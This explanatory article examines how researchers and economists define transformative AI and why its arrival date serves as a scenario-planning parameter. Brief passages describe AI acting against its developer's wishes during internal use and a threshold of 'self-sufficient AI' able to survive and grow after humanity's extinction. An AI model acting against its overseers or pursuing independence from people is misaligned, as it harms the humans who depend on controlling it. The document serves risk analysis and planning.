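# The Date of Transformative AI as a Parameter in Scenario Planning

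## Transformative AI, scenario planning and strategic parameters

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI able to change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when the first such system will exist, but the date matters a lot to people who plan for the risks of advanced AI. A safety treaty that takes eight years to negotiate is of little use if TAI is developed in three. Many planners therefore treat the date as a parameter. They give it several values, work out what the world might look like under each, and ask which of their plans would still work.

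### Transformative AI and existential risk

The term is usually traced to a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines TAI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. The foundation was deciding which causes to fund, and one of its tests was how large an effect a cause could possibly have. Karnofsky thought these two revolutions stood out from the rest of history. Both came largely from new technologies and ideas that people had used their intelligence to develop, so machines that supplied intelligence might set off another such transition. They could do so by outperforming people in a wide range of jobs, or through much narrower abilities, for instance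 by speeding up one important branch of science. Karnofsky also gave a longer list of qualifying capabilities, which is easier to check but still leaves room for judgement.

The field has no shortage of rival terms. Matthijs Maas, in the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. A few of them come up constantly alongside TAI:

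- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The test is breadth of ability, whatever the machine goes on to do to the world.
- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the milestone in the large surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. It means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so cost counts as well as skill.
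- Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. That is a higher bar than AGI.

Karnofsky meant TAI to be, for the most part, less restrictive than any of these. The comparison used an older, weaker definition of HLMI as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For example, a system might transform society by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments to test them, yet fail at much of what an ordinary adult can do.

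Many planners care about the date because of existential risk, or "x-risk", which covers human extinction as well as futures in which people permanently lose control or live under a lasting dystopia. Most disasters are not existential. A massive cyberattack, for example, could do enormous damage without directly threatening humanity's future. In *Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* (2024), Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a non-profit that researches advanced AI scenarios, argued that planners still cannot ignore these lesser disasters. Misinformation produced with AI might erode society's ability to respond to a larger threat, while an accident might act as a warning and lead to better precautions.

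### Scenario planning and forecasting

Scenario planning is a group of methods for testing strategies against several plausible futures. Planners write a small set of contrasting scenarios and ask how each strategy would fare in each. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, trace the practice to the French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military in the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s.

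A case they describe illustrates the purpose of the method. In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy. Until then, the centre had planned around whichever destination in space the sitting president preferred. A team from outside the leadership drew up three futures, including one in which the centre served as an "integrator" linking NASA with commercial and international partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios. But the integrator idea survived, and the centre later formed alliances and industry partnerships along those lines. A plan based on the leaders' best guess in 2005 would have left out that future.

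Scenario planning can also be an empty exercise. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of climate scenarios at 24 major Australian companies, many of which treated the work as a disclosure formality. Most gave little detail on how they had built the scenarios or how the scenarios had affected their strategy.

Governments now use scenario planning for AI. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of the year 2030. AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in the scenario called Slow Burn, and outperforms experts at virtually all of them in Take-Off. The report assumes no new intervention by the UK government in any scenario, so that a department can add its own policy to each and see where the policy fails. It assigns no probabilities to the scenarios and stresses that they are not predictions.

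Unlike scenario planning, forecasting puts a probability on an event or a date, and others can later check its accuracy. If forecasts of TAI were reliable, planners could prepare for the most likely date, insure against the others, and have much less use for scenarios. Katzke argues for scenario planning in AI on the grounds that the forecasts are not reliable. Experts disagree too much, and forecasters lack a reference class, a set of similar past events from which to estimate how often such a thing happens.

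The evidence for disagreement is good. The report on a large survey of AI experts, which Katzke cites, warns that the answers differed so widely that few respondents could be close to the truth, and that the answers also changed with the wording of the questions. Forecasting specialists have struggled too. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, found that its forecasts only narrowly beat chance. A second analysis, of a different set of questions, assessed Metaculus's forecasts more favourably but still found that AI questions tend to be harder than most.

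In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, some of them subject experts and some "superforecasters" with proven records of accuracy, had incentives to persuade one another about long-term risks. After months of debate, the experts still gave much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well on them, so the results do not yet show which group to trust. Near-term questions are an imperfect guide to skill at long-range ones, but they are the only ones that can be scored so far.

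Even a planner who knew which expert to believe would still face that expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts about AI to disagreement between experts, and the rest to the uncertainty that individual experts expressed about their own answers.

Katzke uses survival as an example of something with no reference class. Nobody can count how many times humanity has come safely through a transition to a world with TAI, because it has never been through one. That seems right, but it is less clear that the *date* of TAI has no reference class. Karnofsky noted that two transitions of the relevant size had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300, and took this as a reason not to dismiss a third. *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today*, from Karnofsky's blog Cold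 Takes, includes an estimate of 8% by 2036, based only on how long people have been trying to build TAI, how much they have invested and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. This estimate leaves out nearly everything known about actual AI systems, so it should not carry much weight today. It does show that a rough base rate for the date is possible, and that the case for scenarios rests more on expert disagreement than on the missing reference class.

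Katzke presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. The ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most will work in some and fail in others. Planners then need to forecast which of those scenarios are more likely, and they know from the scenario planning what they need to forecast.

### Strategic parameters

To write scenarios, planners must first decide what should differ between them. Maas calls the features that vary strategic parameters, which are "features of the world that significantly determine the strategic nature" of the problem of governing advanced AI. By this definition, a feature counts as a parameter only if its value determines which interventions are appropriate, necessary, viable or beneficial. People who assume different values for a parameter will therefore tend to favour different courses of action, often without noticing that this is why they disagree.

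Katzke gives three common examples of strategic parameters. The first is the timeline to TAI, meaning the time from now until it arrives. The second is takeoff, the course and speed of capability growth around and after the arrival of very advanced AI. The third is the difficulty of technical alignment, or how hard it is to build AI systems that reliably act as people intend. These are all technical, but the Institute for Law & AI also lists other kinds of parameter, such as which actors are developing advanced AI and how effective the various instruments of governance are. In an earlier draft series, *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, Maas wrote that "strategic clarity" consists of a detailed account of the parameters, knowledge of the available options, and a theory for choosing among them. Maas thought that people working on AI governance lacked this clarity and were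 unsure even which nearer-term goals to pursue.

Some parameters are continuous, such as the time until TAI, which could be three years or eleven and a half. Others are discrete, such as the technical paradigm that produces the first TAI. Planners often divide a continuous parameter into a few ranges, because a handful of scenarios is easier to think through than infinitely many. The AI company Anthropic, for example, has divided the difficulty of making AI safe into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases.

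Strategic parameters also differ in how far anyone can change them. Katzke puts the relationship between general intelligence and agency (whether a very capable system will tend to pursue goals of its own) at one extreme, since it is a rigid feature of the world. The existence of international safety standards is at the other, since it depends on policies that people are working on now. A parameter that is fixed for one actor may be something another can change. For example, a small charity has to take the date of TAI more or less as given, while a government that restricts the sale of AI chips, or a company deciding how much to spend on its next model, may be able to move it. Such actors cannot simply treat the date as background, because it is partly a result of their own strategy.

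### The AI Clarity programme

Maas and others had listed timelines among the parameters before 2024. Convergence Analysis then made the timeline to TAI a subject in its own right in its AI Clarity research programme. According to the *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, the whole organisation had only nine people and a budget of $950,000 in 2024, which also paid for its work on policy and public awareness.

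Katzke's article on method opened the series in February 2024. In March, Justin Bullock and Elliot McKernon explained in Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* why the team had picked TAI as its milestone. They liked that TAI has a wide but well-defined scope, focuses on what AI does to society, and does not depend on any specific form of AI. Later that month, Zershaaneh Qureshi's *Timelines to Transformative AI*, also from Convergence Analysis, reviewed predictions of when TAI will arrive, treating the timeline as one of the many parameters Katzke had discussed.

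The research agenda, Convergence Analysis' *AI Clarity*, followed in April. The team would first explore scenarios by identifying routes to existential catastrophe, collecting scenarios that others had proposed, choosing the parameters on which they vary and combining those parameters into new scenarios. It would then evaluate strategies across the scenarios and recommend those that best reduce existential risk in all the plausible ones. The agenda gives special attention to short timelines, in which TAI arrives within about ten years, on the grounds that society would have little time to prepare. In October 2024 Convergence Analysis also brought 25 economists, policy experts and forecasters together in Boston to discuss the economic effects of three scenarios for 2030.

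The longest treatment of the parameter is Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* (February 2025), in which Qureshi set out seven scenarios where TAI arrives by 2035 and argued that together they make such a date plausible. A reader of the online summary questioned whether seven plausible scenarios made that date likely, and Qureshi largely accepted the point. Qureshi had left out an early quantitative model because its results varied wildly with small changes to its inputs. Scenarios like these can show that a date is plausible, but readers still lack an estimate of how likely it is.

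### A term about effects, a date about capability

Defining TAI by its effects leaves its date ambiguous, because those effects come after the system is developed. Karnofsky defines TAI as AI that *brings about* a transition. Bullock and McKernon refer to effects even more directly, defining it as "AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". Yet they also point out that the date on which someone develops TAI is not the date on which it transforms society. Companies have to release the system, other people have to build products on it, and organisations have to change how they work, all of which takes time, though perhaps not much. Qureshi's 2025 report defines TAI as AI *capable of* transforming society, and a footnote specifies that the relevant date is its "initial arrival in a lab setting".

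Some sources separate the development of advanced AI from its adoption or impact. The Government Office for Science holds the year constant at 2030 and treats capability and adoption as separate uncertainties, and its officials accept that very capable AI might coexist with low adoption. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panellists answered one question about when AGI will arrive and another about AI's impact on society by 2040.

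Planning around a single date for TAI is harder. If TAI is AI that causes a transformation, a system that exists only in a laboratory is not yet TAI, however capable it may be, and Maas warns that people may recognise TAI only in retrospect, after it has spread through the economy. If TAI is AI that *could* cause a transformation, somebody has to judge what the rest of the world would do with a system that hardly anyone has used.

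## Which capabilities count as transformative

Planners who date TAI by its first appearance in a laboratory need a test they can apply before the rest of the world has used the system. Such a test is a capability threshold, a list of what the system must be able to do, and at what cost, to count as transformative. Researchers have proposed many thresholds, which differ widely in how much they require. One requires only that AI be able to do most of the work of AI research, while another requires that AI be able to sustain itself and multiply after all humans had died.

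### Karnofsky's detailed definition

Karnofsky's longer list from 2016 is a second, more detailed definition alongside the comparison with historical revolutions. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions, which concern science, paid work, and AI-centred technologies such as surveillance.

The science clause covers AI systems that could do everything human scientists do in developing some new technology, without human help. It also requires that the new technology "ultimately becomes widely credited" as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This second requirement concerns a result rather than an ability, and it would take a long time to meet, because somebody has to develop the technology, it has to spread and change the world, and people then have to agree on what caused the change. They may never agree,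 since scholars still differ over how much the steam engine alone contributed to the industrial revolution, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*.

Karnofsky did not expect laboratories to stop employing scientists. People working with such systems might well make faster progress than the systems would alone. He included the condition that AI *could* work unaided to distinguish these systems from those of 2016, which were nowhere near able to do this.

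The wages clause covers only ability and cost. AI qualifies if it can perform, unaided, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of all wages, for roughly what it would cost to employ people. In principle, a developer could test this without anyone outside the company using the system, by giving it a representative sample of the tasks and comparing the cost with that of employing people.

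Whether an AI counts as transformative can depend on whether its work is measured by jobs or by wages. In a world of ten workers, where four earn $40 an hour at desks and six earn $10 an hour in fields and kitchens, desk work accounts for 40% of the jobs but 73% of the wages. An AI that could do only desk work would pass a 50% threshold for wages but not for jobs. It would still count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition, which joins the two measures with "and/or".

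Karnofsky's list dates from 2016 and will go out of date as the work people do changes. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a simpler test with the same problem, that AI should be able to do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) objects that the set of human tasks changes as machines take some of them over. It suggests that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks that people performed in 1800. A test based on the tasks of 1800 would therefore probably have been passed by now, although people have since moved into new kinds of work.

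The surveillance clause covers surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology advanced enough to be the main driver of a transition, but it doesn't specify what the technology must be able to do. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that widespread AI surveillance was already possible for anyone with enough money and might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent. They argued that whether it does so depends more on politics than on technology. If they are right, no laboratory test could show whether a surveillance system meets the clause.

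Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. A system that satisfies the wages clause but never leaves the laboratory would meet the detailed definition without causing a transition, while AI might also transform society in a way that is not on the list. Karnofsky still thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely cause a transition, and used that definition when making predictions. The wages clause is the most useful part of it for dating transformative AI, because a developer could check it on the day the system was ready.

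### "Causes", "capable of" and "if deployed widely"

Other writers have started from the size of the change and said less about the abilities that cause it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found the definitions of the time too vague to specify that size. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without giving a way to measure "radical". Another placed TAI somewhere between a system for a single narrow task and a superintelligence, a range that includes almost everything.

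"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) proposes three levels, all involving practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI could bring about such change in one area of life, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. Transformative AI could do so across most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could also shift the measures of human progress and well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution did.

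These labels are easy to misread because Karnofsky uses "transformative" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call *radically* transformative. Their term "transformative AI" has a much lower threshold. They suggested that developers might reach it just by continuing to scale up language models, and that AI could change society as much as electricity did, long before any machine had fully human-level abilities.

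Bullock and McKernon's post for Convergence Analysis mixes the two levels. Their definition describes irreversible changes across all of society and resembles the definition they quote for the electricity level, but their benchmarks are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Bullock and McKernon also changed the verb, defining TAI as AI that *causes* the change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include any AI with the *potential* to lead to it, because nobody can be certain in advance that a given system will do so. Bullock and McKernon also quote a conditional definition from the research group Epoch AI, in which TAI is AI that "if deployed widely, would precipitate a change comparable to the industrial revolution". Qureshi's 2025 report, also for Convergence Analysis, returns to potential with the words *capable of*.

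"Causes" and "capable of" both come from the AI Clarity programme, and they can give different dates for the same system. Suppose that in January 2030 a company finishes a system that could transform society. By Qureshi's definition, TAI has arrived. By Bullock and McKernon's, it depends on what happens next:

- The company releases the system, and by 2036 it has transformed society. Bullock and McKernon date development separately from transformation, so they too could date the development of TAI to January 2030. But nobody could be sure of that date until years later.
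- The company shelves the system and never uses it. It causes nothing, so TAI has not arrived.
- A better system replaces it in 2031, before many people have used it, and the newer system transforms society. TAI arrives in 2031.

Developers replace their models so often that something like the last case seems quite likely. The two dates would then be between a few months and a year or two apart, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any forecast. The gap could be much larger if a company or government can hold a system back for long.

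Bullock and McKernon suggest that TAI could transform society when AI "automates a large fraction of current tasks", but they don't specify how large. They cite Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who sets the threshold at near-complete automation, and a Google DeepMind classification in which rapid social change may begin once a general system outperforms at least half of skilled adults. These thresholds are hard to compare because Garfinkel's is based on how much of the work AI does, while DeepMind's is based on how well AI does it.

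### What "if deployed" leaves open

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, needed a definition of TAI precise enough to use in a forecast. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Cotra described TAI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. This definition describes an economic effect. As a proxy, Cotra used a single trained model that would have this effect "if many copies of it were deployed everywhere".

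Cotra had in mind something close to a virtual remote worker, able to do what a person can do over the internet, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. The real system could be superhuman at some tasks and have gaps elsewhere. Filan suggested that defining transformative AI by its impact might be too abstract. Cotra agreed that such a definition was not concrete, but it avoided debates over whether a machine can have feelings, or whether the transition will come from one program or many.

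The proxy also depends on the world in which people deploy the model. Cotra asked what would happen if someone released it into the world as it was at the time of writing. A model that would have transformed the economy of 2021 might make little difference in 2035 if firms already used others nearly as good. Cotra also allowed that several specialised systems might together transform society before any single model could, in which case the date could not be tied to one system. Qureshi describes such a future in a scenario called Intelligent Network.

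Even in a fixed year, "would transform society if deployed" does not specify, among other things, the price of running the system, the number of copies, their reliability, the law, or who deploys them. To see how much these matter, suppose a company has built an AI that can do any task an office worker does at a computer, that such tasks accounted for 55% of the world's wages in 2016, and that a human office worker costs $30 an hour.

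An AI that costs $300 for an hour's worth of work, ten times the human cost, fails Karnofsky's wages clause. If engineers then cut the cost to $25, it passes, even though its capabilities have not changed.

The company has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of the AI. Each works 168 hours a week instead of 40, so together they do the work of 420,000 people. That is a very small addition to the world's hundreds of millions of office workers, but if the company puts all the copies to work on AI research, it has far more researchers than the entire field does today.

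An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot catch its own mistakes will complete about 37% of 100-step jobs without error. At 99.9% per step, it will complete about 90%. A seemingly small improvement in reliability can therefore determine whether an employer still needs a person to do the job.

The law requires a qualified person to check everything the AI produces. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, each qualified person can deliver at most five times as much as before, however fast the AI becomes.

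The company that develops the AI might sell it to everyone, use it only for its own research, or give it to a government that wants to read its citizens' messages. These choices would lead to very different societies. If the company kept the AI for its own research, the public might not know that it exists.

The same system passes or fails depending on the circumstances and on the definition:

| Circumstances | Does work worth over half of world wages at human cost | Would transform society if deployed widely | Causes a transformation |
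|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $300 an hour | No | Unclear, since few employers would pay for it | No |
| Costs $25 an hour, but there are chips for only 100,000 copies | Yes | Yes, if someone makes more chips | Not through office work |
| Costs $25, with plenty of chips, but gets one step in 100 wrong | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Gets one step in 1,000 wrong, but a person must check its work | Yes | Unclear, since the law might change | Slowly, if at all |
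| No such obstacles, but the company locks it away | Yes | Yes | No |

Real products run into the same obstacles. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee debate how much these obstacles will slow AI down. Six years earlier, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which carried lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee knows of no major missing technical breakthrough that explains this. He suspects the causes are the cost of repairs and human upkeep, the work of making the robots more reliable, and thin profit margins.

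Lee's other example is the self-driving car company Waymo. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, but predicting how long it would take to reach 99.99% proved very hard. Waymo now has the technology basically working but, according to Lee, still needs years to build enough cars and get regulatory approval. A test of what the software can do would therefore date the arrival of self-driving taxis years before most taxis are driverless.

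Some authors do fix a few of these conditions. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe asking the economists at a 2025 conference to assume that a "country of geniuses in a data center" already exists. They take the phrase, which comes from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to mean millions of systems, each at least as good as the most brilliant people at almost every kind of mental work, and 10 to 100 times as fast. On those figures, every million copies would do the thinking of 10 million to 100 million people. The range is wide, but most definitions are less specific.

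Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" that fits a similar description. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that the company's descriptions leave key aspects of this system unclear, and that specifying what it could automate is especially important.

### Full automation and faster growth

Economists often define TAI much more strictly than Karnofsky did. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) define it as a suite of AI algorithms that lets unaided machines perform *every* economically valuable task better than humans and so, "if implemented", would fully automate human labour. They quote Karnofsky's historical comparison as though it were equivalent to this definition, and they use TAI and AGI interchangeably, although Karnofsky meant TAI to be the less restrictive term.

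Growiec and Prettner set a high bar because a shortage of people holds back growth as long as some essential part of production still needs them. Until that changes, machines make human work more valuable but cannot replace it. Once machines can do all the essential tasks, including research, an economy can grow just by adding more computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner think growth could then approach the historical pace of improvement in computer hardware, which they put at 20–30% a year.

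A standard economic model shows the difference. Let output Y depend on machines K and labour L according to

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A low elasticity means that machines are a poor substitute for people. Suppose there are 100 units of labour, and the number of machines rises from 100 to 10,000. With an elasticity of ½, output rises from 100 to 198, and no quantity of machines can ever push it past 200. With an elasticity of 2, output rises from 100 to 3,025 and keeps growing as long as people add machines.

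Growiec and Prettner note that growth of this kind can take off even if machines are not perfect substitutes for people. The elasticity of substitution has to exceed a threshold above 1 that depends on the rest of the model. Their definition of TAI therefore seems stricter than necessary for their argument. An economy might take off while people are still better than machines at some valuable but inessential work, such as performing live music.

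*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) still uses this definition, almost word for word, and compares three scenarios. In the first, people use AI only as a tool. In the second, AI fully automates some of the essential tasks, and in the third and most extreme, TAI automates all of them. The second scenario could include AI that does work worth half of the world's wages, so Karnofsky might say that TAI had arrived when these economists would say it had not.

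Another group of economists judges whether AI is transformative by economic statistics rather than capabilities. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, start from the observation that in industrialised countries output per person has long grown at a fairly stable rate and workers have long received a fairly stable share of income. AI may be transformative in the sense that it breaks one or both of these patterns. By this test, AI could be transformative without speeding up growth if it moved enough income from workers to the owners of capital.

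*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines TAI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs. If it normally grows by 1% a year, the threshold is between 3% and 5%.

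This is a far lower bar than Cotra's tenfold increase in the growth of the whole economy. Ten years of 4% productivity growth would let an economy produce about one and a half times as much from the same inputs, while an economy that doubles every two and a half years would be 16 times as large after ten. In their earlier draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mentioned a threshold close to Cotra's that others had proposed, output growth of at least 30% a year. They also cautioned that any given indicator may lack a sharp boundary for TAI, and recommended tracking many, from computing power to wages and interest rates.

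Anyone can check a growth threshold against published figures, but the figures arrive late and may be wrong. In the conference volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue that GDP statistics miss much of what AI does, for example when it provides a free service. Ben Jones argues in the same volume that the need for physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt new things would delay the effects of even unlimited machine intelligence. Growth might therefore stay below the threshold for years after a laboratory had built an extremely capable system.

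Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal have used both kinds of definition. Their research agenda defines TAI by productivity growth, while their conference began from a description of what the AI could do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) again uses a conditional, describing a technology that "could usher in" economic change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. These definitions are reasonable for economists, who mostly want to know what such AI would do to the economy. A planner who applied a date from one of these works to another's definition could be wrong by many years.

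### AI that needs no people

Cotra has also proposed a threshold, self-sufficient AI, for people who worry that AI might drive humanity extinct. As Cotra and Lee discuss it, this is a population of AI systems with enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to keep growing without any human labour, mental or physical. If a plague killed everyone, the AI systems could still repair their equipment and mine quartz to make chips. Cotra reasons that AI would have to reach this point before it could wipe out humanity and survive.

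This threshold, unlike those based on what a system can do, requires the mines and robots to actually exist. A system in a laboratory therefore cannot meet it, however intelligent it is.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not to arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never arrives. They agree on much of the technology. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary *cognitive* abilities within ten years, but expects robot bodies to hold it back.

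Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make the existing bodies useful, and the remaining task would mostly be to produce more of them. Lee thinks the bodies are poor too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, and a human body heals itself and can work for decades. A robot that must return to the factory every week for a new elbow motor is not economically viable, even if its software is perfect. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots.

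They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this know-how, because automating the work is profitable, and that very capable AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Cotra adds that AI might bypass humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps based on biology.

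Cotra describes full self-sufficiency as a late milestone, and thinks that weaker versions will probably matter more for policy. In one such version, an AI civilisation still needs some people, who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee's figure is tens of millions, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody in Chile for the 1% of the work that its robots cannot do. Even so, Lee thinks this version could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency.

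### AI that does AI research

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) adopted a less demanding definition of TAI, which shows how a definition can change a forecast date. Cotra had previously pictured a model able to do nearly everything that remote workers do, and scientific research in particular. Automated science would produce better technology, which would speed up science further. Under the new definition, AI would only need to do most of the work of AI research and engineering, making AI progress many times faster. The improved AI could then automate the rest of science.

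Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so a smaller model might be enough, and developers could afford to train one sooner. This would bring forward the date of TAI even if Cotra's view of every technology had stayed the same. Lowering the threshold can never delay the date, because any system that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one.

Cotra's probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and the year by which Cotra thought TAI 60% likely moved from about 2064 to 2050. Cotra listed the reasons roughly in order of importance, with the lower bar first. Cotra had also underestimated how much computing power a dollar could buy, by a factor of nearly ten, and had seen AI improve faster than forecasters expected on several tests. The post does not separate the effects of these changes, so the whole shift of 20 percentage points cannot be attributed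 to the lower bar.

Cotra gave a simplified example in which human researchers would need ten years from some starting point to build an AI scientist. If they were suddenly given AI systems that made their field progress ten times as fast, they would need only one year. If the starting point is the arrival of those systems, the lower bar is met one year before the higher one, rather than the ten years it would be without the speed-up.

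The choice of threshold hardly matters if Cotra is right about the speed-up. Otherwise it matters a great deal, because the lower threshold then marks a date when AI companies have changed but the rest of society has not yet. Qureshi's report for Convergence Analysis reviews the main reasons for doubt. Research may run short of computing power or energy however many AI researchers there are, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A threshold for AI research is easier to define than one for society, but using it to date transformative AI assumes that wider change will soon follow.

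It is also less simple than it looks, because AI can take over research to different degrees. In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three milestones by asking what would happen to a field if all the people in it stopped work:

- *Adequacy.* The machines could make at least some progress alone. Farming has not reached this point. Farmers would lose well over 90% of their yields without machines, but without people they would lose everything.
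- *Parity.* Losing the AI systems would slow the field down more than losing the people would. People may still be better at many important parts of the work.
- *Supremacy.* The field would be more productive without people. This is already true of chess, where a human partner only gets in the computer's way.

Cotra defines AI research as fully automated when the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and see progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra admits is fairly arbitrary. This point falls a little beyond parity. Cotra expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more. Depending on the milestone meant, "AI that can do AI research" could therefore refer to dates about three years apart, even for a single forecaster who expects very fast progress.

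The same milestones apply to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, but Cotra expects AI to reach them later there than in research. Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast, for example from three years to six or nine.

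## Why the date marks arrival in the laboratory

Two planners can agree on what a system must be able to do and still give different dates for TAI. One may count from the day the system first exists inside a company and the other from the day it has changed the world, and a good deal can happen in between. Qureshi's 2025 report uses the earlier date.

### From training to transformation

In their post for Convergence Analysis, Bullock and McKernon distinguish the development of TAI from the transformation it causes, and list the steps by which a large language model reaches the public. The developer gathers and cleans data, trains the model and fine-tunes it. A small group of users then tries a test version, and the developer responds to their feedback before releasing the model widely. New applications and changes in how people work follow.

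The list omits the period in which the developer uses the model itself. Employees test a new model before anyone else sees it, and they may also use it to write code or run experiments. For TAI this period could be long, because a company whose model can speed up AI research might gain more by keeping it than by selling it.

Release can also happen in stages. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anyone who dates those abilities by their release has to decide whether giving testers access counts as release.

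Different things can go wrong at each stage, so the preparations have different deadlines:

| Stage | What can go wrong from this point | What should already be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Training finishes | Someone steals the model | Security against theft |
| The developer uses the model internally | The model acts against its developer's wishes, or gives a few people a large advantage over everyone else | Tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring, rules on who may use the model and for what |
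| Release | Customers misuse the model | Safeguards in the product, stronger defences outside the company |
| Adoption | People lose their jobs, and institutions come to depend on systems they do not understand | Retraining, benefits, liability rules |
| Transformation | Earlier mistakes become hard to reverse | All of the above |

Qureshi adds in a footnote on the laboratory date that the timing of deployment and diffusion also raises strategically important questions. The report leaves those aside, so it does not cover, for example, how long a developer might hold TAI back or who would get access to it first.

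Qureshi's phrase "in a lab setting" fits either of the first two rows of the table. A model can finish training weeks before anyone discovers what it can do, and engineers often extend a finished model's abilities by giving it better tools. A difference of a few weeks will not matter for most purposes, since nobody can forecast TAI to the nearest month.

### Reasons for the choice

Neither Qureshi nor Bullock and McKernon argue at length for dating TAI by its arrival in a laboratory. They give some reasons in passing and leave readers to reconstruct the others.

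Qureshi says the date matters because it determines how urgent action is and which policies and safeguards people can put in place "before society is radically transformed". Taken literally, this is a reason to use a later date, when society changes. If a company builds TAI in 2032 and society changes radically in 2038, a government has six more years to act. The argument supports the laboratory date only if people must finish preparing by the time the system exists, which Qureshi does not say. Some preparations, such as security against theft, do have to be ready by then. Unemployment benefits can wait, and a government would probably design them better once it could see which jobs were disappearing. A planner who applies the earliest deadline to everything will seldom be late, but will do some of the work too soon and with too little information.

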